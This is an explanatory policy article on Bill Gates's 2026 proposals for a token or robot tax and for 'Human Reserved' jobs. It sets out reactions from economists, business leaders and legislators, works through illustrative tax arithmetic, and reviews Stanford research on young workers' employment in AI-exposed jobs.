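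Tokens are harder to tax than robots, which stay in one place and do one kind of work. In Hutchinson's ABC News report, Oren Etzioni said Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". Etzioni is a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Gates's Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded. He supported a robot tax but compared a token tax to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because it would measure effort rather than the number of workers displaced.

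In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, written for GeekWire, Etzioni compares a school class learning calculus from an AI tutor with a model that replaces a 40-person customer service centre. The class uses tokens continuously, while the customer service model might use relatively few. A token tax could therefore fall most heavily on education, one of the uses Gates wants to spare.

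Etzioni also thinks tokens are too cheap to fund a safety net. The price of using a model that matched an early version of ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Revenue per token from a percentage tax would have fallen by the same factor of about 280. A fixed charge would avoid that fall but would become a much heavier tax as prices dropped. A charge of $1 per million tokens would have added 5 percent to the 2022 price and more than 1,400 percent to the 2024 price. Total revenue might still grow, because people use far more tokens as they get cheaper and newer models cost more than old ones, but the effect of any given rate could change greatly within two years.

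His last objection is that governments couldn't collect the tax. AI models now run on laptops and phones, where no company counts the tokens for billing, and on servers in countries that may refuse to adopt the tax. He worries that taxing American AI services would make Chinese models look cheaper. A government could reduce this problem by taxing the customer, wherever the servers are, as many countries already do with foreign streaming services. It would still struggle to tax a model that a company downloaded and ran on its own machines.

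The tax lawyer Xavier Oberson, one of the first academics to propose a robot tax, thinks countries should start preparing now for AI taxes. He told Transformer, in *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, that an international agreement on them could take as long as the one on taxing multinational companies. If the tax proves unnecessary because there are still plenty of workers, he sees no harm in having prepared.

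Etzioni is less critical of a robot tax than he should be. He would support one "tomorrow", because employers pay payroll tax every year but write off a robot in the first year. As the $50,000 comparison shows, the write-off only matches the deduction employers already get for wages. A robot tax also fails the test he applies to a token tax, since it would charge as much for a robot that helps a nurse lift patients as for one that replaces the nurse. Bryson thinks both parts of Gates's proposal go wrong because robots are "uncountable". A warehouse might have one system controlling 500 carts, and it isn't obvious whether that makes one robot or 500. She would tax the people who make money from the machines.

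### Taxing customers or companies

Taxing AI became a respectable idea among economists during 2026, often in the form of a "compute tax" on the processing power it uses. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calling such a tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". PYMNTS, a payments news site, quotes the economist Anton Korinek telling the Wall Street Journal that half a year earlier he had heard the idea only in "very select circles".

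Korinek himself opposes taxing computing power for now. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, published an article in January that draws a line between AI that people buy for themselves and AI that companies use to make something else. They would tax the first and leave the second alone. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic council at Anthropic, which the article discloses.)

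Under their plan, someone who pays for a chatbot would pay a tax on its tokens, much like sales tax. A factory that used the same model to design parts would pay nothing, because otherwise the tax would build up at every stage of production and discourage investment. They would also tax a robot's pizza delivery but not the purchase of the robot. They compare taxing computing power today to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

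Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax, but almost the reverse of the one Gates wants. Gates hopes to discourage employers from replacing people, whereas Korinek and Lockwood would exempt those employers. Their tax would raise money without slowing automation. It would also fall on people who use chatbots to study or to ask about their health, unless the government exempted them too. Muresianu lists Korinek and Lockwood among economists who want to tax robots, but in this article they advise against it.

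They might change their minds if AI systems ran companies on their own and put nearly all the proceeds into more computers and power stations. Few people would then earn wages, and consumers would get little of the output, so taxes on work and spending would not raise much. Governments would have to tax the machines' growing wealth directly. Gates's argument fits this distant case better than 2026, when people still own the companies and spend the profits.

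Several other experts think the debate is too narrow. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* warns of a "fiscal illusion" in which politicians believe that a small AI tax has dealt with the national debt. It recommends taxing income from capital more effectively in general. Muresianu would prefer a value-added tax, a kind of sales tax that most rich countries already have. Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner studied several possible futures in a July paper. Its abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Dynan, Elmendorf, and Sheiner on AI and Fiscal Policy* (2026), describes the nature, timing and size of AI's effects as "highly uncertain". That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer taxes that, unlike a token tax, would work whether or not AI takes many jobs.

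Business leaders also objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected the tax within two days of the essay.

### A "unit of labour"

Gates later offered a version of the tax that seems to meet Etzioni's main complaint. In an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, published on 29 September, he suggested that governments define a "unit of labour". Whether a person or a robot supplied it, "you are paying the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay", according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). FICA is the US payroll tax law. TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) reports that Gates thinks the money could come from what companies save by automating.

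This is close to what Gates said in 2017, and it is clearer than the essay. Unlike a token tax, which falls on computing, it would fall on displaced work. Someone who used AI to learn calculus would owe nothing, because no worker had lost a job. The tax would be difficult to apply because someone would have to define a unit of labour.

Taxing AI work by the hour would be difficult, although hours are the obvious unit because many people are paid that way. An AI system might draft a contract in 20 seconds that would take a lawyer five hours. Taxing the company on 20 seconds of work would make the tax worthless, but to tax it on five hours, officials would need to know how long a lawyer would have taken and decide which lawyer to use for comparison. They would also have to decide how to tax a company that asks for 30 drafts and throws away 29 that it would never have paid a lawyer to write.

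Counting tasks has a different problem, because machines have been taking over tasks for centuries. A spreadsheet does arithmetic that once occupied rooms of clerks, and it would be absurd to tax every office for those clerks. The law would therefore need a starting date, and officials would eventually be comparing companies with a workplace that nobody remembered.

Governments could instead charge companies for each worker they lay off because of AI. TechSpot mentions a California county that wants businesses to pay a fee when robots take someone's job. But an employer can avoid such a charge by never hiring. Etzioni cites Stanford research that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed work. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. He says the damage is arriving "as jobs that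 never get posted". A new company with three employees and a lot of AI would also avoid the charge, even if it took all its customers from a company with 300, because it wouldn't have laid anyone off.

Klein's interview also leaves open what the 7.65 percent would apply to. If it applied to the price of the AI, it would raise very little if the AI is cheap. Applying it to the wage the worker would have earned would raise much more, but someone would have to estimate that wage for a job that may no longer exist.

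### What different tax rates would do

An example with invented figures shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a company can replace a worker with $6,000 of AI tokens a year. The worker earns $50,000 a year and costs the company $53,825 including the employer's payroll tax. Assume also that the AI does the job equally well and the company has no other costs.

| Tax rate on tokens | Tax | Total cost of the AI | What the company saves by replacing the worker |
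|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 | $47,825 |
| 10 percent | $600 | $6,600 | $47,225 |
| About 128 percent | $7,650 | $13,650 | $40,175 |
| About 797 percent | $47,825 | $53,825 | Nothing |

A 10 percent tax adds $600 to the cost of the AI, which would hardly deter an employer saving more than $47,000. It also recovers less than a tenth of the $7,650 in payroll tax that the government loses when the worker goes. Recovering all of it would take a rate of about 128 percent, or about 211 percent if the worker also paid around $5,000 in income tax. Making the AI as expensive as the worker would take a rate of about 797 percent.

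In this example, the tax might save the Social Security budget without saving the job. Any rate from 128 percent to nearly 797 percent would replace the lost payroll tax and still leave the company better off without the worker. The tax on a "unit of labour" that Gates suggested to Klein would do the same if it recovered the full $7,650.

When AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, the tax can change the company's decision. With a 10 percent tax, the company would keep the worker if the AI cost more than about $48,900. The government would then collect nothing from the token tax but would keep collecting payroll tax. Replacing a worker for such a small saving is the so-so automation that Acemoglu and colleagues want to discourage, so a mild tax could do some good here. But AI prices have been falling fast, and a job that AI can do for $50,000 this year may soon be cheap enough to automate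 despite the tax.

A rate of 128 percent would also be hard on everyone else. If it applied to all tokens and the AI company passed it on, a student's $20 monthly subscription would cost about $45.50. Gates would exempt education and medicine, but the government would then have to check what people use their tokens for, since a law firm could call its contract-drafting system a training tool to qualify.

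The government can also recover some of the money through the existing corporate tax. Once the company replaces the worker, it has $47,825 less to deduct from its profit each year. If it keeps that saving as profit, it owes about $10,000 more in corporate tax, which is more than the lost payroll tax. This lends some support to Muresianu and Bryson, who say governments should tax the profits. But Gates expects competitors to automate too and cut their prices, so most of the saving would go to customers, leaving little extra profit to tax. A tax on spending, like the one Korinek and Lockwood recommend, could collect some of that saving from customers.

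None of these taxes would keep this worker employed, and neither would removing the tax incentive Gates complains about. If Congress abolished the employer's payroll tax, the worker would still cost $44,000 more than the AI. Fortune (2026) reports that two members of Congress have proposed a credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee a company retrains, but that would cover little of the gap. To keep a person in the job when AI is this much cheaper, a government would have to tax AI at several times its price, pay most of the worker's wage itself, or forbid the company to use a machine.

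## Which business leaders and politicians supported or rejected the tax?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the most prominent business leader to answer Gates. He rejected the tax because he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Several politicians and executives had called for a tax on AI before Gates published his essay, but few of them seem to have responded to it.

### Jensen Huang's answer

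Huang replied that week in an interview on *The Claman Countdown*, a Fox Business programme. He said he loved "the heck out of Bill" but didn't "see what he sees", so his remedies would also differ (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). In his experience, companies that become more productive "don't lay off people, they hire more people", because most want to grow and higher profits let them invest. He accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and says the people affected will need support.

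Huang also expects a boom in skilled trades. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create ‘hundreds of thousands’* (Fore, 2026) quotes his claim that chip plants, computer plants and data centres are creating hundreds of thousands of jobs "as we speak". A month before the essay, he had already told Axios that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI could destroy half of American jobs (*Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

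Huang didn't reject taxes in general. "I'm in favor of taxes," he said, adding that there were probably "lots of different ways to approach this", but Pringle's report doesn't quote him naming one. The report also mentions that he is "perfectly fine" with taxing the very rich more. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says He’s ‘Perfectly Fine’ With Billionaires Tax* (2026) shows that he said this on Bloomberg Television on 6 January, about a tax proposed in California, not Gates's proposal. The California proposal was a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of about 200 billionaires. Huang was worth about $156 billion at the time, so he would have owed nearly $8 billion.

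A tax on billionaires could pay for the retraining Gates wants, but it wouldn't slow employers down in replacing workers with machines. Huang sees no need to slow them down, so he disagrees with Gates mostly about jobs and less about tax.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells the chips that produce tokens. Huang has explained the demand for those chips by saying that "everybody wants to make more tokens" when tokens are profitable, according to CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on AI profitability*. A token tax would make tokens less profitable. Huang could still be right about jobs despite Nvidia's commercial interest.

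His argument about hiring works for some companies. If AI lets 100 people do the work of 150, their employer has to sell 50 percent more to keep all 100 busy. A software company might manage that, since people find new uses for software when it gets cheaper (Gates makes the same exception), but a payroll department can't, because the number of payslips depends on the number of employees. And if a company grows by taking customers from a rival, the rival may lay off as many people as the company hires.

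Data centre construction is booming. Fore reports that QTS, a data centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had about 10,000 workers on its sites a year ago and expects 40,000 by the end of 2026. But most builders leave when a data centre opens, and hundreds of thousands of jobs are a small share of an American workforce of more than 160 million. Fore also cites an estimate that 2.1 million skilled trades jobs could go unfilled by 2030. These vacancies help Huang's case only if people who lose office jobs can become electricians. Gates expects most new jobs to need skills that take many years to learn (Gates, 2026, *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the full Italian translation of his essay).

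Pringle contrasts Huang's hiring argument with Gates's claim that the tax system nudges employers towards machines. The two are compatible, because a company can grow and hire people while still buying more robots than it would without payroll tax, which makes workers more expensive.

### Bernie Sanders and the essay

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, gave the clearest political response. In a post on X on 30 August, he endorsed Gates's warning about jobs and wrote that Congress "must stand up to the wealth and power of the Big Tech oligarchs", according to Benzinga (2026). The lines Benzinga quotes do not mention a tax on tokens or robots.

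In June, Sanders proposed a different tax, under which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would each make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). This would do little to discourage employers from using AI. It might even encourage them, because a public that owned half of OpenAI would get richer when companies bought more tokens. Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders that month and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies.

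Searches by name found replies to the essay from Huang and Sanders, but none from the congressman Ro Khanna, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang or the investor Mark Cuban. There was no separate search for statements by governments or trade unions, so some of them may also have responded.

### People who already wanted to tax AI

Greg Casar had the most developed plan. He and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August, almost three weeks before Gates published his essay. The New York Times interviewed Casar about the bill because of the essay.

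Casar's reasoning is close to Gates's. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), published in May, he complains that an employer who replaces a worker with a robot saves payroll tax, a saving he calls "functionally a tax break". He is less apologetic than Gates about slowing companies down, and describes slower adoption as "a feature as much as a bug". He also has less faith in retraining, which he compares to giving swimming lessons to the passengers of the Titanic. His bill would instead create a Work Protection Administration, modelled on the Depression-era agency that employed millions of Americans, to employ people directly.

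Under the bill, an AI company would owe 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5 percent. For most sales, the 3 percent charge would be larger. The token charge would apply to a company that processed far more tokens than it charged for, perhaps because it gave its chatbot away.

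In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI models. He called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his economic interest, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). In June 2026 he said governments might need a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. They could fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). He also wanted incentives for employers to keep their staff, so he shares Gates's aim of slowing job losses, but he would tax AI mainly to share out its profits.

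Anthropic itself has been more careful. It published a list of policy ideas that includes "finding new ways to generate government revenue" if AI destroys jobs quickly, but says the proposals don't necessarily represent its positions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the taxes pending in Congress.

*The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), a May newsletter from The AI Daily Brief, describes other supporters, including Cuban and Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan who proposed "a modest fee" on companies' use of AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to start by taxing the energy that data centres use. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent charge on tokens, with the money set aside for displaced workers, and said his company was willing to pay it.

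The previous example, in which a company replaces a $50,000 worker with $6,000 of tokens a year, shows how small these taxes are. The table assumes that the AI company passes the whole tax on to its customer and that unemployment is low.

| Proposal | Tax | Added to a $6,000 token bill |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | 3 percent of AI revenue, or 2 percent of the value of tokens if that raises more | $180 |
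| Amodei | 3 percent of revenue from AI models | $180 |
| Weinberg | 10 percent of the price of tokens | $600 |
| Sanders | Half of three companies' stock, once | Nothing directly |

The employer saves almost $48,000 by replacing the worker, so none of these taxes would stop it from doing so. Casar hopes to slow job losses, but his tax would mostly raise money at its starting rates. A 3 percent charge is also far smaller than the huge tax reform Gates described to Axios.

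It is harder to tell who on Wall Street supports the tax, because the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted doesn't name any banks or investors. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, sounds more like Huang. Fore reports that Gray predicted a "huge boom in blue-collar employment", but that remark doesn't show what he thinks of the tax.

The token tax also had opponents in the technology industry well before August. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, said the tax would make foreign models more attractive, according to The AI Daily Brief. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Windows at Microsoft, asked people to "imagine a bit tax in 1995". A tax on every bit of data would presumably have held back the early internet. The comparison fits a fixed charge per token better than Casar's bill, which taxes the value of tokens.

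Casar's bill was unlikely to pass when he introduced it, because Democrats were in the minority in the House. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* reported that they were keen to regulate AI if they won the House in the autumn elections. Republicans have been more willing to track job losses than to tax AI. Two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Jon Husted, joined two Democrats in proposing that the government keep better track of layoffs caused by AI. *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Trump phoned Huang during a summit on 14 September and called fears about AI a "hoax". Trump was dismissing warnings that AI could threaten humanity, not responding to Gates on tax, but he seems unlikely to sign Casar's bill.

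### Is AI already reducing employment?

Gates supports his claim about young workers by linking to the November 2025 edition of a study from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment had fallen by 16 percent among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to others their age. The researchers released a new edition on 12 August, two weeks before Gates published his essay, and it contains evidence for both him and Huang.

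The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. They compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

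So far, Huang is right about total employment. It rose by about 6 percent in the sample, and even in the most exposed group employment rose by about 4 percent. The researchers found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 who worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, there were about 110. The study reports this difference as a 19 percent gap. About half the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment in this age group fell by only 2 percent, so the gap doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of young people's jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

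The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. They didn't lay off more of them, and young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. Young people's employment fell in jobs where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in jobs where people mostly use it for help. The researchers identified the two kinds of jobs from Anthropic's records of what people ask its chatbot Claude to do. The difference points to a drawback of a token tax, which would charge for both kinds of use.

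Critics had suggested that rising interest rates were to blame, since companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) argued that rates did not explain the especially large fall in entry-level hiring. The August edition supports this conclusion. Over the period, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes this figure.

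Education is a more serious problem. When the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference falls from 18 points to about 9. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8, and they can no longer rule out that it is zero. They can't tell whether something else has made life harder for graduates or AI is replacing the kind of written, teachable knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. If AI is replacing that knowledge, allowing for education hides part of AI's effect.

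The researchers also found that jobs more and less exposed to AI had followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Gates reports the fall among young workers accurately, but the researchers make no forecast, so his claim that the trend will continue and spread to other jobs is his own.

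The chief executive of Adecco, a large Swiss recruitment company, takes a view closer to Huang's. The Next Web reports him as arguing, though not in reply to Gates, that AI is changing jobs rather than destroying them. It also reports that some employers have quietly rehired people they had replaced, generally on worse terms, and that Swiss research has found fewer advertisements for entry-level jobs. An employer can keep the same number of jobs and still leave beginners worse off, for example by hiring an experienced person who uses AI where it would once have hired a trainee. The Next Web mentions a Harvard study that found this pattern in start-ups built around AI, which were hiring fewer junior and more senior people. Adecco's chief executive may therefore be right about the number of jobs without contradicting the Stanford study.

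Casar's bill ties its tax rates to unemployment, which partly avoids the disagreement about the future. The rates should stay low if Huang is right and rise if Gates is. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so companies could stop hiring many of them without raising the national unemployment rate much. The higher tax rates might not take effect until the harm had spread well beyond young workers.

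### Public worry about jobs

Most Americans share Gates's expectation that AI will lead to fewer jobs, according to a Pew survey that Fortune cited alongside his proposal. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, two months before the essay. The share who expected fewer jobs rose most among people under 30, from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it was 63 percent in 2026.

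Pringle wrote in Fortune that 73 percent of young people believed they would get fewer career opportunities. But Pew had asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. A young nurse could expect fewer jobs overall and still feel safe in her own.

The question didn't mention a tax either. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs might want to tax it, but might equally prefer Sanders's public fund or a basic income, or think no government action would help.

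## What did people take "Human Reserved" jobs to mean?

If AI is much cheaper than a worker, a mild tax won't save the job, and a government may have to ban the employer from using a machine. "Human Reserved" jobs are the part of Gates's plan closest to such a ban. But he hasn't drafted a rule, and his examples range from jury service to construction, so reporters and columnists supplied their own details and described several different policies.

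### Permanent and temporary protection

Gates told Axios that a country could reserve some jobs for people "forever". It could protect others for a limited time to help people who can't realistically change careers, such as factory workers late in their working lives.

Gates's examples that seem to call for permanent protection are an odd mixture of whole jobs, single tasks and a civic duty. The professionals who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease had jobs that a robot might one day take. Telling a patient that they have an incurable disease is one task within a doctor's job. A country could reserve that conversation for doctors and still let AI read the scans and choose the drugs, and the hospital would then need fewer doctors. Gates also suggested childcare and jury service to Axios. Keeping juries human may matter a great deal to a defendant, but it would save no jobs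 because nobody makes a living from jury service.

Gates was already using "reserve" in something like this sense in early 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying "There will be some things that we reserve ourselves for", with professional baseball as an example. Baseball doesn't need a law to protect it, because fans pay to watch people play. Some parents might likewise pay extra for a human nursery teacher. But few people buying a house care who laid the bricks, so only a government could protect the 55-year-old construction worker in Gates's essay.

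Gates told Axios that in education and health care "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* treats these fields as an in-between category. In Tom's Guide's *‘Human Reserved’*, Amanda Caswell suggests that a teacher might use AI to plan lessons for each pupil while still teaching the class, and a doctor might use it to analyse test results while remaining responsible for the patient.

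This kind of protection keeps a person in the role, but it doesn't fix how many people are employed. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and 40 teachers, one for every 25 pupils. If AI takes over enough marking and planning for each teacher to manage 40 pupils, the school needs only 25 teachers. The other 15 would lose their jobs even though every class still had a human in charge. Protecting them would also take a rule on class sizes.

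### Ban, tax or moral choice?

The New York Times read the proposal as a ban. In the version reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, it reported that Gates thinks some jobs "should be prohibited from being replaced by AI", but "prohibited" is the reporter's word. The National and others quote the essay as saying "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do", which is as much a prediction as a demand. Tom's Guide quotes a firmer line, "We should designate some jobs as Human Reserved", but "we" could mean a parliament, a profession or the public.

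A ban is still the best reading of the permanent form of reservation. Gates asks how a country would keep companies from using robots in reserved jobs, which only makes sense if there is a rule against it. A ban fits poorly with his plans for schools and hospitals, where he wants AI to help. Calling the policy a ban can also mislead readers about how long the protection would last. The "Never" in Allwork.Space's *Bill Gates Proposes ‘Human-Reserved’ Jobs AI Should Never Do* (2026) fits the conversation about an incurable disease but not construction work, which Gates might be happy to see robots do in 15 years.

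The Next Web took almost the opposite view and reported that "the mechanism he proposes is tax rather than prohibition." This treats two proposals as one. HRD lists the reserved jobs and the tax as separate steps that Gates wants governments to take, and Aberdeen and Grampian Chamber of Commerce reports that he "also" called for a tax. The mistake is understandable, since Gates names no penalty or inspector for reserved jobs and the tax is the only instrument he describes. But a tax couldn't do what he wants in his father's case, because a hospital that paid it would still be free to let a robot break the bad news.

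The news site Decrypt ran a headline about jobs from which people can't be fired. But a job would be reserved for people in general, not for whoever holds it now. A care home could fire a careless carer as long as it hired another person. Temporary protection is closer to Decrypt's description because it is meant to help the people who have the jobs today, but Gates doesn't say that employers would have to keep particular workers.

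Indian readers may instead have pictured a quota. ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era* (2026) describes Gates's idea accurately, but in India "job reservation" usually means quotas of government jobs for disadvantaged castes and other groups. Gates hasn't proposed a quota, though it would be an alternative to a ban. A law could require a company to have people do a certain share of its work and let the company choose which work.

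Other commentators were more interested in the moral question than in the legal one. Redmond Channel Partner argues that Gates turns automation from an engineering question into "a political and cultural one". Forrest and Caravello, two lawyers who present a podcast for the firm Paul, Weiss, took a similar view. In *Bill Gates on the “Turbulent AI Era”*, they describe reserved work mainly as jobs that involve important contact between people, and Caravello liked that each country could choose which jobs to reserve. Caswell and the columnist Stephen Bush were also sympathetic to the idea.

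The story about Gates's father and the comparison with nature reserves both support this moral reading, but it covers only half the idea. Nobody thinks a wall is better because a person built it, so the moral argument doesn't explain why Gates would reserve construction jobs. He would protect construction workers because they have no other work to move to.

### Where the 40 percent came from

The 40 percent Gates mentioned to Axios was the largest share of jobs he could imagine a country reserving at first, even in "a very extreme form" of the idea. He had found that figure harder to reach than he expected.

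According to GeekWire, Gates arrived at the figure by working with Claude to try out shorter working days and earlier retirement, so that more people could share the remaining work. This makes the figure harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 4,000 hours, and a country reserves 30 percent of that work. The reserved 1,200 hours would make 30 full-time jobs, or 40 jobs of 30 hours a week. If Gates was counting in this way, 40 percent of people could have a job while machines did 70 percent of the work. Earlier retirement would also reduce the number of people who need a job.

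The 40 percent figure applies only "at first." Care of the dying, childcare and the other work Gates would keep for people permanently make up far less than that share of employment, so most of the reservations would presumably be temporary, and the total would shrink as older workers retired.

The coverage left out most of these conditions. In *The Human Reserved imperative*, a column for The Standard, the Hong Kong technology commentator Fong presents the figure as Gates's estimate of what governments could "realistically" do. *Bill Gates Proposes Robot Tax and Human-Reserved Jobs*, a news item on the website of Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI tools, presents the figure as part of the proposal and attributes it to the essay, which does not contain it.

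| Source | What became of the 40 percent |
|---|---|
| Axios | The most Gates could reach, at first, in "a very extreme form" |
| Canadian HR Reporter | A "ceiling" in the most extreme version of the idea |
| The Next Web | The most that a country could "realistically" reserve |
| Fong | What governments "could realistically reserve" |
| Enterprise DNA | A proposal to ring-fence "up to 40% of jobs" |

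Canadian HR Reporter's use of "ceiling" is fair because its article keeps the word "extreme". The word "realistically" reverses Gates's meaning. He was testing how far the idea could go, and he seems to have been disappointed by the answer. In the United States, which has more than 160 million workers, even the extreme version would leave about 96 million jobs unprotected. AI wouldn't necessarily take all of them, since employers might still prefer people for many.

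### What would happen if a country reserved bricklaying?

Axios lists four practical questions about Human Reserved jobs: which jobs qualify, who decides, what stops companies from cheating, and what a country can do when foreign competitors automate the same work. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Gates raises much the same questions in the essay and also asks how long the protection should last. He has not yet answered them in any detail.

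Gates's test for reserving a job, as ThePrint quotes it, is whether machines would displace "a large number of people who can’t easily change jobs". A country with thousands of bricklayers in their fifties who have never done anything else could reserve bricklaying on that basis, but roofers, lorry drivers and bookkeepers might also qualify. Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence*, a critique on a technology consultancy's website, warns that politically influential professions could win protection while more vulnerable workers go without. For example, lawyers would find it easier to make their case to a parliament than agency cleaners would.

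The country would also have to decide whether to protect the trade or only the people already in it. If it protects the trade, builders will go on hiring 20-year-olds, who in 35 years will be 55-year-olds who have only ever laid bricks, so the temporary protection would never end. If it protects only today's bricklayers, the problem disappears as they retire, but young people lose a way into work. The second choice fits Gates's reasoning better, because his argument is about workers who are too old to start again.

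Permanently reserved jobs have the reverse problem, because they will always need new recruits. Serious Insights points out that if AI does all the work beginners learn from, a country will eventually run out of people qualified for its reserved jobs, so it would have to protect apprenticeships too.

Gates expects people to settle these choices "in public" and said countries "will need to learn from each other", according to The National. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026) suggests possible decision-makers besides governments, including independent regulators, workers' representatives, companies that advertise a human-only service, and customers who refuse to deal with a machine. Companies and customers could probably keep some therapists employed, but they would do little for bricklayers, because a buyer who can't tell whether people or machines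 built a house will choose the cheaper one.

Existing Canadian law offers little basis for reserving jobs for people. Canadian HR Reporter notes that the country last made a meaningful change in 1973 to its federal rules on jobs lost to technology. The rules require employers to give notice and consult their workers, but they cover only about 6 percent of the workforce and don't prevent the job losses. No government had adopted a Human Reserved scheme when the article appeared.

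Once the law was in force, builders would have good reason to break it. Canadian HR Reporter cites a JPMorgan estimate that a humanoid robot can now work for less than $10 an hour, while an American warehouse worker costs about $30. If bricklaying had the same gap, a builder who illegally used a robot would save about $20 an hour, or $40,000 for each bricklayer over a 2,000-hour year. Other estimates suggest that humanoid robots are still slower than trained workers, but even a robot that took twice as long would save about $20,000.

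The simplest way to cheat would be to employ one bricklayer to press the machine's start button. Fong predicts this kind of "tokenistic corporate compliance", and also doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish technology that assists workers from technology that displaces them. A machine that lifts heavy blocks might let a 55-year-old bricklayer with a bad back work for another ten years, but it might also let one bricklayer do the work of two. An inspector could count bricklayers or measure how much of each wall a machine had built, but neither number would show whether the machine was assisting workers or displacing them.

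Serious Insights would avoid some of this by reserving particular decisions instead of whole occupations, and by giving the person who makes them real authority. Without that authority, a hospital could comply with the law by paying someone to approve whatever the AI recommended. This approach would work well for a doctor or a judge, but it does nothing for a bricklayer, who needs a wage more than control over decisions.

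Laying bricks on site would face less foreign competition than making wall panels, which can be imported. A factory abroad could use robots to make the panels and sell them to builders who are not allowed to use robots themselves. The builders' country would then have to tax or ban the panels, or let its protected bricklayers lose their work to imports. Serious Insights warns that reserved occupations could become trade barriers in one of the four futures it considers, where AI rules differ widely between countries. Forrest and Caravello observe that Gates raises the trade problem without trying to solve it. The problem would be worst for the factory workers he mentioned to Axios, whose products compete with imports, and mildest for carers, whose work has to be done in person.

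All this would make houses more expensive. Etzioni, the computer scientist who opposed Gates's token tax, objects to temporary protection because freezing the number of workers saves the job only "for a while" and raises the price of the service in the meantime. Gates would presumably reply, as he does about the tax, that a rich economy can tolerate a little inefficiency. That argument is stronger for one trade over ten or fifteen years than for 40 percent of all jobs. Fong would add a universal basic income, which would give the bricklayers money to live on but not the work that Gates wants to protect.

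### Who would do the caring?

Etzioni accepts Gates's other reason for reserving jobs, agreeing that a robot shouldn't tell someone they have an incurable disease. He describes Human Reserved jobs as Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one", objecting that Gates assumes a human is available to do the work.

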